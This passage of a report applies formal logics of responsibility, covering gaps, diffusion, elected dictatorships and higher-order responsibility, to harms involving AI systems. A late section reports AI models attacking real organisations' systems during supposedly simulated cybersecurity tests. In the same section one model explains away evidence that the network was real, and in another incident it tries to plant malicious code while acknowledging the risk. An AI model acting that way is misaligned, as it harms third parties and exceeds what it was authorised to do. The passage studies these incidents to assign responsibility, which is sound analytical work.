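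### What Ramírez Abarca proved

Ramírez Abarca gives axioms for a logic that combines choice, knowledge, intention and both oughts. He proves that they are sound, so every formula derivable from them is true in all of his models. When he published the system in 2023, it was an open problem whether they are also complete, that is, whether every formula true in all the models is derivable.

He did prove completeness for a variant in which each history has two values, one for objective oughts and one for subjective oughts, and the two can be unrelated. To do so he had to drop the axiom Sφ → ¬O¬φ, so in the variant it can be true that a driver subjectively ought to stop and objectively ought not to.

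## When does nobody count as responsible?

A definition that clears some of the people involved in a harm may clear all of them. Philosophers and logicians then speak of a **responsibility gap**, or responsibility void: a bad outcome occurs that was not already settled, and no individual meets the definition. Write R(a, φ) for "agent a meets the chosen definition of responsibility for φ". In a model with agents a₁ to aₙ, there is a gap when this formula is true:

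φ ∧ ¬□φ ∧ ¬R(a₁, φ) ∧ … ∧ ¬R(aₙ, φ)

If R(a, φ) is true of two or more agents, there is **diffusion of responsibility**. This may not be better than a gap. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) warn that diffusion often leads to a "circle of blame", or to bystanders who each leave it to someone else to step in.

Because the formula contains R, the same case can have a gap under one definition and none under another. When Alice and Bob push the parked car, active responsibility has a gap and passive responsibility has diffusion. (Writers on AI also use "responsibility gap" for harms that come from a system that is not a moral agent, which is a different problem.)

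### Two refusals

Jiang and Naumov discuss a clemency case with the reverse pattern. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can petition for clemency, and the execution goes ahead unless both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent.

If the board and the governor decide at the same time, the case has the same structure as the river case in which either company's load is enough to kill the fish. Each refusal guaranteed the prisoner's death, which wasn't already settled, so both are actively responsible under the weak condition. But neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner lived, so nobody is passively responsible.

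| Who refuses? | Active (weak condition) | Passive (guarantee reading) | Passive (others-fixed reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | board and governor | nobody | nobody |
| Only the board | board | nobody | board |
| Only the governor | governor | nobody | governor |

On the guarantee reading, nobody counts as responsible in any history where the prisoner dies. On the others-fixed reading, an agent who refuses alone is responsible, but when both refuse, neither is, because neither could have prevented the death while the other still refused.

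Some cases have a gap in both active and passive responsibility. Jiang and Naumov describe another salsa team of Ann, Bob and Charles. At the opening ceremony, a woman and a man from each team must appear in the same colour. Each team member owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate and turn up in red, white and blue, so the organisers disqualify them. Nobody's choice guaranteed this, since the other two could still have produced a match. Nobody could have guaranteed a match either. On the others-fixed reading of "could have prevented", however, each of them could have prevented the disqualification by changing costume, so the case becomes one of diffusion instead of a gap.

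### Choosing in turn

A common remedy is to have agents choose one after another, each knowing the earlier choices. An agent is then passively responsible for φ if φ occurs and, when her turn came, she had a choice that would have guaranteed ¬φ whatever the later agents did.

For the salsa team, any order closes the gap, but the order determines who is responsible for a disqualification.

| Order | Passively responsible |
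|---|---|
| Ann, then the two men | both men |
| One man, then Ann, then the other man | Ann and the man who chooses last |
| The two men, then Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses first, each man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If she chooses between the men, she can match the first and the last can match her. Diffusion is absent only when she chooses last, because she can always match one of the men and neither of them could have guaranteed that she would.

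The clemency case has a responsibility gap whether the board or the governor decides first. In practice the board goes first. If it supports the petition and the governor refuses, the governor is passively responsible. But if the board refuses, nobody is responsible, because the governor can't overrule the board and the board couldn't have guaranteed that the governor would agree. If the governor goes first, the same gap arises with the roles swapped.

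Having agents decide in order can add to the people who are passively responsible but can't remove anyone. Someone who could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did can still do so when her turn comes, and someone who couldn't may gain that power by learning what the others have done. An order can therefore close a responsibility gap or create diffusion, but it can't open a gap or remove diffusion. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, see traffic rules as an application, since a "give way" sign puts the drivers' decisions in order so that a particular driver is responsible if they crash.

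### Elected dictatorships

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that a procedure ending in "yes" or "no" has no gaps for passive responsibility if and only if it is an **elected dictatorship**. The procedure may have several steps, people may act simultaneously at each step, and everyone knows what has happened so far. A **dictator** at some point in the procedure is an agent who can guarantee either outcome from there. In an elected dictatorship, every possible course of events passes through a point where somebody is a dictator.

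In one example, a dean can decide a question personally or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can ever guarantee the result. The dean could have guaranteed either result at the start, and so is responsible even for what the committee decides.

A dictator could have guaranteed the outcome that didn't occur, so she is passively responsible for the one that did. Conversely, suppose that a procedure has no gaps, and consider the first point on some course of events where someone can guarantee an outcome. Suppose Alice can guarantee "yes" there but not "no". Nobody else can guarantee "no", because Alice could stop them. If she plays to keep her guarantee of "yes", then at each step at least one continuation must leave her unable to guarantee "no", since otherwise she could have guaranteed it already. If we follow these continuations to the end, the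 outcome is "yes" and nobody could have guaranteed "no" at any point, so the procedure has a gap, which contradicts the assumption. Alice can therefore guarantee "no" as well, which makes her a dictator.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds for anyone who dislikes both gaps and dictators, because it depends on the strong requirement that somebody be responsible whichever way the decision goes. To launch Minuteman II missiles, the American president must give the order, and then two officers must turn their keys simultaneously. If the missiles fly, all three are passively responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If they don't fly, nobody is, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. Naumov and Tao count this as a gap. It would matter if the country had needed to retaliate, but not to someone who worries only about wrongful launches.

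Jiang and Naumov consider only gaps in responsibility for bad outcomes, so some procedures without gaps are not elected dictatorships. One example is the salsa team when Ann chooses first. If Ann and Bob both wear red, the team qualifies and nobody is passively responsible for that, but this gap doesn't count because qualifying isn't a bad outcome. Having Ann choose last also avoids diffusion, but it makes her a dictator because she can match or clash with whatever the men are wearing.

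The theorem also fails with three possible outcomes. Suppose Alice strikes one of three candidates off a list and Bob appoints one of the other two. Bob could have prevented whichever appointment he makes, so there is no responsibility gap. Yet at no point can either of them guarantee whichever of the three outcomes they choose.

The result is more complicated when people don't know everything that has happened so far. Here Naumov and Tao again require a responsible agent to have known how to prevent the outcome. There is still no gap if every course of events includes a point where somebody knows how to bring about either outcome. This is no longer necessary, but somebody must still know how to bring about one outcome and have some way, perhaps without knowing it, to bring about the other.

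Avoiding diffusion also leads to dictatorship. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures with any number of outcomes in which agents act one at a time with full information. They prove that every such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If there are only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start.

The converse fails because a mechanism with a dictator can still have diffusion. Under the US Constitution, Congress can reject a bill, or pass it and override the president's veto, so Congress is a dictator in a model that treats it as one agent. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote by secret ballot, because people vote simultaneously. Such a vote has no dictator and no diffusion,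 but with three or more voters, there is no diffusion only because no voter is ever passively responsible for anything.

### Responsibility for different features of an outcome

Gaps and dictators are also connected under a weaker definition of responsibility. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, require that the agent's action pass the NESS test and that she had an alternative less likely to contribute to the outcome. She need not have been able to rule out the outcome.

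Braham and van Hees ask who is responsible for each feature of an outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is split equally between three candidates: a male theorist, a female theorist and a male econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in favour of the male theorist. A member who voted for the female theorist contributed to the appointment of a theorist, and could have made that less likely by voting for the econometrician. She is therefore responsible for the appointment of a theorist but not for the appointment of a man. A member who voted for the econometrician is responsible for the appointment of a man but not for the appointment of a theorist. Braham and van Hees call this **fragmentation**, because different people are responsible for different features.

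The theorem covers decisions with at least three possible outcomes. A procedure for such decisions has a dictator if it never produces a gap for any feature and never fragments responsibility. Fragmentation differs from diffusion, since two people who are responsible for exactly the same features share responsibility without fragmenting it.

Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than dictators or gaps. But fragmentation makes blame harder to compare. To judge whether the member who voted for the econometrician is less responsible for the appointment than the chair, we would have to decide how much each feature matters. Another objection is that the theorem requires a responsible person for every feature, including trivial ones such as the appointment of someone bald. Braham and van Hees concede this but reply that their proof doesn't need all the features, so the gaps are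 unlikely to be confined to trivial ones. They leave open which features it does need.

### How hard is it to find a gap?

Jiang and Naumov studied how hard it is to check a procedure in which each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a propositional formula defines which combinations of actions are acceptable. They proved that checking for the absence of diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for the absence of gaps is Π₃-complete. Problems in Π₂ ask whether a statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" is true, and problems in Π₃ add another "for every" after "there is a y such that". A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

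These classes come from the quantifiers in the definitions. A procedure has no gap if *for every* unacceptable combination of actions *there is* an agent with an alternative that would have been acceptable *for every* choice by the later agents, which gives the three layers of Π₃. It has no diffusion if, *for every* unacceptable combination and every two agents, at least one of the two lacked such an alternative. An agent lacks one if for every alternative *there is* a later choice that would have made the outcome unacceptable, so two layers are enough.

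Jiang and Naumov prove that checking whether a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is only Π₂-complete, although one would expect it to be as hard as the harder of the two separate checks.

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can perform any of these checks on every procedure described by a compact formula. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* gives a fast method for procedures written out as a complete tree. But if twenty people each make one yes-or-no choice, that tree has 2²⁰ endings, more than a million.

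### Responsibility for the gap itself

When the clemency board refuses first, nobody is passively responsible for the prisoner's death. The board could have guaranteed that there was no such gap in responsibility by supporting the petition. The governor would then have had the power to save the prisoner, and would have been responsible if the prisoner had died. The board is therefore responsible for the gap, which means it has **second-order responsibility** for the death. If nobody has second-order responsibility either, someone may have third-order responsibility, and so on.

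Jiang and Naumov illustrate the higher orders with three factories, each with enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first, then B, then C.

| Who is the first to dump? | Who is responsible for the dead fish? | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | first |
| B | B | second |
| A | A | third |

If C is the first to dump, it could have saved the fish. If B is the first, it couldn't have guaranteed their survival, because C might have dumped anyway, but it could have ensured that C would be responsible if they died. If A is the first, it couldn't even have guaranteed that there would be no gap, because B might have dumped. But it could have ensured that somebody had first- or second-order responsibility for any deaths.

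Jiang and Naumov prove that no gap remains at order *n* if *n* agents each act once, in order and with full information, and some combination of their actions avoids the harm. They treat one such combination as a safe plan. If everybody before the last agent kept to the plan, the last agent could have prevented the harm. If everybody before the last two agents kept to it, the first of those two could have kept to it too, which would have guaranteed that any harm was the last agent's responsibility. Each step back towards the first agent adds at most one order.

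Shi had already proved in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that the gap eventually closes in any game where agents take turns, even if they act more than once. Closing it takes at most one order fewer than the number of possible endings. For the three factories, this bound is seven, while Jiang and Naumov's is three. The gap may close earlier, but checking whether responsibility up to order *d* is enough is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete, so each extra order raises the complexity by two levels.

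Taking turns is essential here. If the board and the governor decide simultaneously, the gap contains every history where the prisoner dies. Neither can guarantee that he lives, so neither can guarantee that there is no gap, and the gap remains at every order.

Shi's main example is the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. In 2014 he petitioned for clemency. The governor supported him, but the board had made clear that it would refuse. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the governor decide alone. Suppose that the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused clemency. Neither could have guaranteed Beach's release, so nobody would have been passively responsible for his staying in prison. But both would have had second-order responsibility, because either could have let the governor decide. In fact, the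 state's House of Representatives approved the bill, and the governor freed Beach in November 2015.

Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility because it can single out an individual where group responsibility would not. If factory A holds back and then B and C dump in turn, only B has second-order responsibility. But diffusion can return at the second order, as the Beach case shows. It also seems odd to clear C only because B, which did the same thing, went first.

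The idea fits managers best. In another example from Jiang and Naumov, nobody reviews a conference paper because the committee's chair never assigned it to anyone. The chair's fault was failing to make somebody responsible. The clemency board did something worse, because it ensured that an innocent man would die, and "you should have left it to the governor" hardly describes what was wrong with its decision.

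### Other ways to close a gap

*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) discusses the more familiar remedy of holding the group responsible. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

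This remedy always works in the logic if the agents' actions determine what happens. Whenever an outcome wasn't settled, all the agents together could have prevented it, so some minimal group could have too. In the clemency case, that group is the board and the governor together. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019) start from such groups but also require that the group knew enough to carry out its strategy. They then divide responsibility among the members.

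In their example, four leaders visit a king, each with one pill. Two pills contain 1 and 3 grams of poison, and the other two contain 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. A gram of one cancels a gram of the other, but 4 grams of either are fatal. All four leaders drop their pills into the king's wine, which leaves 4 grams of antidote, and he dies. No leader alone could have ensured his survival. The minimal groups that could have are the leader with the 5-gram pill plus any one of the others, and the other three together. Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide responsibility. If we simply give a group the value 1 when it contains one of these minimal groups and 0 otherwise, the leader with the 5-gram pill gets a half and each of the others gets a sixth.

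A problem with this remedy is that the group may not be able to bear responsibility. List holds that a group can be responsible only if it can make moral judgments and act on them, has the relevant information, and has control over its choices. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians in a stampede can't. It is doubtful that the board and the governor meet them together, because the law gives each a veto so that they can check each other, which is nearly the opposite of acting as one agent. The state they both serve might qualify. Blaming companies doesn't always help either, since collective responsibility also appears to have gaps, which Collins describes in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*.

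List also warns against arguing that groups must be responsible because there would otherwise be gaps. Perhaps some harms are nobody's responsibility, as with natural disasters. Hein Duijf, whose comments List reports, adds that every claim about a gap relies on a background theory of responsibility. An unwelcome gap is a reason to revise something, but we could revise the conditions for individual responsibility instead of counting groups as responsible. In *The Logic of Responsibility Voids*, Duijf (2022) develops this approach by modelling several conceptions of responsibility and working out when each rules out gaps.

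One revision is to accept active responsibility under the weak condition. In the clemency case, whoever refused is then responsible, which is the natural verdict. The revision works even better when people take turns and nothing is left to chance. Shi proves that exactly one agent's choice then settles any outcome that wasn't settled at the start, so there is never a gap or diffusion. But the revision can put all the responsibility on whoever acts last. If two companies take turns to dump and both loads are needed to kill the fish, only the second company is actively responsible.

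Shi finds such verdicts unsatisfactory for credit as well. A doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days and cures him on the seventh settles that the patient recovers, but the patient might have died at any time before that. Shi therefore proposes a stricter form of active responsibility, which also requires that the agent could have guaranteed the outcome from the start and never lost that ability. Together, this form and passive responsibility leave no gap when two agents take turns, but they can leave one when there are three. In the imagined version of the Beach case, the board fails the stricter test because the legislature could have taken away its veto.

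When people choose simultaneously, it may be that nobody counts as responsible, even with only two agents and the weak condition. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who have agreed to meet but forgot to say where, and who go to different places. Neither guaranteed that they would miss each other, and neither could have guaranteed that they would meet. Under contributive responsibility, both friends are responsible, because both choices were necessary to guarantee the missed meeting. But responsibility is then no longer tied to having had a better option, since nothing either friend knew could have helped them avoid the outcome.

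Another revision keeps that connection but, following the definition that Braham and van Hees use, requires only an option that would have made the agent less likely to contribute. If the board and the governor each thought the other might support the petition, both are responsible when both refuse. The two friends are still not responsible, because both places were equally likely, and that seems fair.

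Whether anyone counts as responsible also depends on which options we expect people to consider. In the **discursive dilemma**, three committee members vote on whether a job candidate is good at research, teaching and administration, and they will invite the candidate to an interview only if a majority says yes to each. Each member thinks the candidate fails on just one criterion, and each picks a different one. Every criterion therefore gets two votes out of three, and the committee invites someone every member would have rejected. The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that no member is responsible. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have made the invitation less likely by voting no on every criterion.

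That means voting against one's honest opinion. Someone who thinks the members had a duty to vote sincerely can still say, with Pettit, that there is a gap. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) show in *The problem of no hands* that allowing insincere votes removes the gap under rules where meeting an extra criterion never counts against a candidate, such as the rule in the discursive dilemma. Under some other rules, a committee can still reach a decision that every member did the most they could to avoid.

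## Who is responsible when an AI system and its operator cause harm together?

In the clemency case, everyone involved could bear blame for a decision. If one of the parties is an AI system, there may be a responsibility gap even when a definition identifies a responsible party, because that party may be unable to bear blame.

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

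*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability is the blame that concerned Matthias. Accountability means explaining and justifying what happened, either to other people in general or to the public. "Active responsibility" here means a forward-looking duty to prevent harm and is unrelated to the stit definition of the same name.

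Matthias's argument requires both that no human has enough control and that the machine itself can't be responsible. Most of the debate is about the first premise. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, replies that blame requires only partial or indirect control, which the people who deploy a system usually have. If they neither intended the harm nor acted carelessly, and it was entirely beyond their control, there may be no one to blame, as when a pedestrian runs in front of a careful driver. Khomkhunsorn therefore denies that there is a culpability gap, but thinks the gaps in accountability and active responsibility are real, partly because people who rely on automation stop seeing its results as their own.

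*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) accepts the second premise but concludes that the gap is "a mirage". If software can't bear any responsibility, it can't take any away from designers and operators. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) finds the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

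Others still think there is a problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an autonomous system may have no human operator, for example if it trades stocks from bank accounts it controls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility in current systems of AI agents can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced. It could lie with an agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent, and agents also trigger one another.

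### Is software an agent in a stit model?

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) holds that AI systems can cause harm but can't be morally or legally responsible for it, because they "cannot choose not to act as they do". The obvious way to express this in stit logic is to give the system a single choice cell containing every open history.

With only one cell, the system can't meet any of the definitions, so it counts as part of the environment, like the rain that ruined the vase. It can't be actively responsible, because an agent with one cell never deliberatively sees to anything. Passive responsibility would require φ to be true although ¬φ was settled, which is impossible. The others-fixed reading and contributive responsibility fail as well, because adding an agent with one cell to a group never changes what the group guarantees.

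This is stricter than Porter and colleagues intend, because they count an AI system as causally responsible if it passes the NESS test. To agree with them, we have to give the system a cell for each thing it might do, and decide separately whether it can bear blame. Bentzen treated the device in Jones's head this way.

The formal theory doesn't determine which model is right. If a program is deterministic and its input is already fixed, its output is settled, so one cell seems correct. If its output is partly random, several histories are open, but stit logic doesn't specify whether they differ because of the system's choice or because of chance.

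The decision can affect what we conclude about people too, as the next example shows.

### An alert and a locked button

The following model is an illustration made for this report. A faulty factory machine will injure somebody unless it stops. A monitoring system can raise an alert or stay silent, and an operator can press the stop button or not. The button is locked unless the alert is on, so the harm is avoided only if the system raises the alert *and* the operator presses the button.

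In the first case, the system and the operator act at the same moment. This has the same structure as the clemency case, with the system and the operator in place of the board and the governor. In the second case, the operator sees whether there is an alert before deciding. The table uses the weak condition for active responsibility and the guarantee reading for passive responsibility.

| What happens | Active, simultaneous | Passive, simultaneous | Active, operator sees alert | Passive, operator sees alert |
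|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, operator presses | no harm | no harm | no harm | no harm |
| Alert, operator doesn't press | operator | nobody | operator | operator |
| Silence, operator presses | system | nobody | system | nobody |
| Silence, operator doesn't press | both | nobody | system | nobody |

When the AI system and its operator act at the same time, the results are the same as for the board and the governor. If there is an alert and the operator can see it, the operator can guarantee safety, and is responsible under every definition for not doing so.

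If the system stays silent, the harm is settled before the operator's turn, whether or not the operator presses. Only the system is actively responsible. It isn't passively responsible, because the operator might have ignored an alert. So if the system can't bear blame, nobody can be blamed. Second-order responsibility also falls on the system, because it could have made the operator responsible by raising the alert.

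If we instead treat the system as part of the environment, the alert is a matter of chance. The system then drops out of the table, and nobody is responsible in the third row. The operator's responsibility can change too. Suppose both act at once, there is an alert and the operator doesn't press. If the system is an agent, the others-fixed reading holds its alert fixed, so the operator could have prevented the harm. If the alert is a matter of chance, we can't hold it fixed, because pressing would not have ruled out silence. The operator is then not passively responsible on either reading. It is odd for a person's responsibility to depend on whether we classify software as an agent, and this seems a good reason to model the choices as sequential whenever the operator can see the alert first.

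People also made choices before the fault developed. By never running the machine, the company that installed it could have guaranteed that it injured nobody. Adding that earlier choice makes the company passively responsible for the injury, even if the system has only one cell. *Agency and Architectural Limits* takes a similar view, and Jiang and Naumov suggest that responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. The same reasoning applies to the stock-trading system without an operator, as long as somebody set it up and could have chosen not to.

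But this closes the gap too easily. Anyone who runs a machine that could injure people is passively responsible if it does. Requiring knowledge hardly narrows this down. The company knew that running the machine didn't guarantee safety and that leaving it off would, so it is informationally responsible however careful it was. To distinguish careful companies from careless ones, we need an ought or a standard for acceptable risk. Khomkhunsorn's "blameless harm" implies such a standard, because it requires that nobody was negligent.

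### An open button and no alert

Suppose the company removes the lock, so the operator can stop the machine safely at any time. But a fault is invisible from the outside, so without an alert the operator can't tell a shift with a fault from a normal one. The system raises alerts only when there is a fault, though it sometimes misses one.

| Without an alert | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Operator lets the machine run | somebody is injured | nobody is injured |
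| Operator stops the machine | nobody is injured | nobody is injured, but production is lost |

There is a fault, the system gives no warning, the operator lets the machine run, and somebody is injured. The operator guaranteed the injury and could have prevented it, so they are causally responsible, both actively and passively.

Informational responsibility is different. Ramírez Abarca's passive form has two clauses about knowledge:

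- *The operator could have knowingly prevented the injury* (◇K[o]¬injury). This is true, because stopping prevents an injury whether or not there is a fault.
- *The operator knew that letting the machine run wasn't preventing the injury* (K¬[o]¬injury). This is false. As far as the operator could tell, it might have been a normal shift, in which letting the machine run guarantees that nobody is injured.

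The operator is therefore not informationally responsible. Under Naumov and Tao's simpler definition of blameworthiness, which has only the first of these clauses, the operator is blameworthy. This would be true even if a fault occurred only once in ten thousand shifts, and the operator could avoid blame only by stopping the machine every time.

This is a formal version of the worry that operators are blamed for harm they couldn't foresee. Porter and colleagues want their framework to expose such "overloading" of some people with responsibility. They argue that people must be able to do in practice what their role requires, with the support available, and that expecting someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly, for example, is unrealistic. *Agency and Architectural Limits* makes operators responsible for verifying what a system does, but the operator in this factory has no means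 of doing so.

Jiang and Naumov give a real example of how causal definitions can single out the wrong person. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind, breaking his neck. In their model, braking guaranteed a collision whatever the lorry driver did, and driving on would have avoided one. Under the causal definitions, the uncle is therefore the only person responsible for the crash, although he braked to obey the law.

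The system isn't actively responsible, because its silence didn't guarantee the injury. The operator might have stopped the machine anyway. Nor is the system passively responsible, because an alert wouldn't have guaranteed safety. When the button was locked and the system stayed silent, only the system was responsible. By unlocking the button, the company has moved all the causal responsibility for the injury to the operator without giving the operator any new information.

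One way to assign the system some responsibility is to apply second-order responsibility to knowledge, although Jiang and Naumov develop it only for agents with full information. If the system had raised the alert, either nobody would have been injured or an operator who knew about the fault would have been informationally responsible. So the system could have guaranteed that there was no informational gap. This depends on the alerts being reliable. If they also go off during normal shifts, an operator who hears one still can't tell whether there is a fault, and may know no more than if there had been no alert.

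### Influencing another agent

The open button raises a more general problem. The system's silence clearly affected the operator's decision, but we can't express this by saying that the system saw to it that the operator let the machine run.

If the two act simultaneously, independence rules this out, because whatever the operator saw to would already have to be settled, as the proof about Alice and Bob showed.

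Having the system choose before the operator isn't enough to avoid the problem. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, prove that no choice now can guarantee that another agent will deliberatively see to φ at the next moment. Suppose the system's choice did guarantee this about the operator. No choice can separate histories that are still undivided at the next moment, so the guarantee would cover every history open then. φ would be true on all of them and therefore settled. An agent can't deliberatively see to what is settled, so the system's choice can't guarantee that the operator will do so.

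Lorini and Sartor's solution is to guarantee only what the other agent will do if they follow their preferences. Write X for "at the next moment" and r_b for "agent b is making a choice that b prefers". Agent a **influences** agent b to bring about φ when

[a]X(r_b → D_bφ)

where D_bφ means that b deliberatively sees to φ. In their example, there are an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. One agent eats the apple. The other prefers apples to bananas and bananas to pears, so the only preferred choice left is the banana. The second agent could still eat the pear, which is why eating the banana is a free choice, but the first has influenced the second to eat the banana.

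They also define **strong influence**, which further requires that the second agent's preferences would have led to a different result if the first agent had acted in some other way. If the second agent would have eaten a banana whatever the first did, the first influenced that choice only in the weaker sense.

With the open button, an operator who hears no alert prefers to let the machine run, and one who hears an alert prefers to stop it. When there is a fault, the system's silence therefore strongly influences the operator to bring about the injury. This finally distinguishes the system from a bystander. But it stretches the original idea of influence, because Lorini and Sartor have in mind agents who change other people's options or the payoffs of those options, as threats and bribes do. Silence changes neither, so we must read "prefers" as "prefers given the available information".

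*Influence and Responsibility* (Lorini and Sartor, 2015) defines **influence-based responsibility**, which corresponds to the law on accomplices: an agent has it when they cause another agent to commit a violation. This definition fits someone who bribes an official. It fits the factory case less well, because an operator who had no way of knowing about the fault has arguably committed no violation to which the system could be an accomplice. In that case, the law would need to treat the influence itself as the wrong.

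Influence also offers a way to trace responsibility through the chains of agents that *Agents of Chaos* raises concerns about. Lorini and Sartor's logic can express a user influencing one AI agent to influence another. But each agent's response has to be certain, given its preferences. If an agent responds to the same prompt differently on Monday and Tuesday, the user hasn't influenced it in this sense.

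### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to that report, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the misconfiguration.

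The following classification is the present author's, not Anthropic's. Let φ be "somebody breaks into a real organisation's system".

The people who set up the tests didn't guarantee φ, because a model with internet access could have left real systems alone. But they are passively responsible, because they could have ruled φ out by isolating the tests from the internet. Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented the incidents. If either Anthropic or its partner could have isolated the tests without the other, there is diffusion of responsibility between them. Anthropic's statement that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" doesn't contradict this, since it concerns what to do next.

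Neither of them has passive informational responsibility, because they thought the tests were isolated and so didn't know that they were failing to prevent φ. The operator with the open button didn't know either, but these two could have found out by checking the connections beforehand, and that operator had no such check. To represent the difference, we have to add an earlier moment at which they choose whether to check, which makes it a question of negligence.

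If we treat the models as agents with more than one choice cell, each broke in when it could have refrained, so each is causally responsible, both actively and passively. The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth and is based on the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked.

| Model | What its written reasoning indicated | Informationally responsible for φ? |
|---|---|---|
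| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise. | yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was a simulation. | no |
| An internal research model | Everything was a simulation, until it realised otherwise and stopped. | no |

The answer for Opus 4.7 depends on how we describe the outcome. If φ is "somebody breaks into a real system *without permission*", Opus 4.7 isn't informationally responsible either, because it assumed that the target was in scope.

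These results don't match Anthropic's own view of the incidents. Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, which explained away strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and made it clearer that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, went ahead with its attack much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic calls the fault in Mythos 5 "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

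The operator K can't distinguish an agent that talks itself into ignorance from one that nobody could have informed. It represents only whether an agent can rule out that it is in a simulation, so both agents get the same excuse. The condition for recklessness does better because it depends only on whether the agent had ruled out that it was causing the harm. Mythos 5 several times responded to signs of a real network by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which suggests it hadn't ruled out that it was causing harm.

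It is also hard to establish what a model knew. In July Anthropic reported that the models had *believed* the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim, saying it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions from what the models wrote. Any claim about an AI system's informational responsibility will need the kind of evidence Anthropic then gathered, such as whether the system acts differently when the facts available to it change.

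In a separate incident investigated by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often acknowledged it might harm a real person and continued anyway. The case that the model acted knowingly is stronger here, but the attack failed. Since the harm φ didn't occur, the model isn't responsible for it under any definition that requires φ to occur, and we would have to appeal to responsibility for taking a risk instead.

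In Lorini and Sartor's sense of "influence", the people who wrote the instructions did not influence the models to attack real systems, because the result wasn't certain. The research model stopped its attack in the actual incident but carried on in most of the reruns.

If the models don't count as agents, the only agents are the people who set up the tests. There is no gap in causal responsibility, because those people could have prevented the incidents through isolation, whatever the models did. There is a gap at the informational level, because the people didn't know and the models can't bear blame. Matthias's problem therefore arises here only if we also excuse the people for not having checked.

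### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem according to which such gaps become unavoidable once AI agents are autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and AI agents, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. They propose four axioms:

- **Attributability:** an agent has a share only if its action affected the probability of the outcome.
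- **Foreseeability bound:** an agent's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and its information.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop in which each member affects the next and which includes at least one person and one AI agent. Each AI agent gets a score between 0 and 1, the product of two numbers. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the loop, and let *n* be the number of agents in the smallest such loop.

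The proof starts with a lemma that there are outcomes nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability bound then limits each share to at most 1 − Λ, so the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call 1 − 1/*n* the **Accountability Horizon**. For a loop of three agents, it is about 0.667. In their hospital example, a physician works in a loop with a diagnostic model and a treatment recommender, and Λ is only 0.175, so the theorem doesn't apply. In a trading example, Λ is 0.621, just below the horizon. If greater autonomy among the trading agents raised Λ to 0.7, the shares could add up to at most 0.9, leaving at least a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

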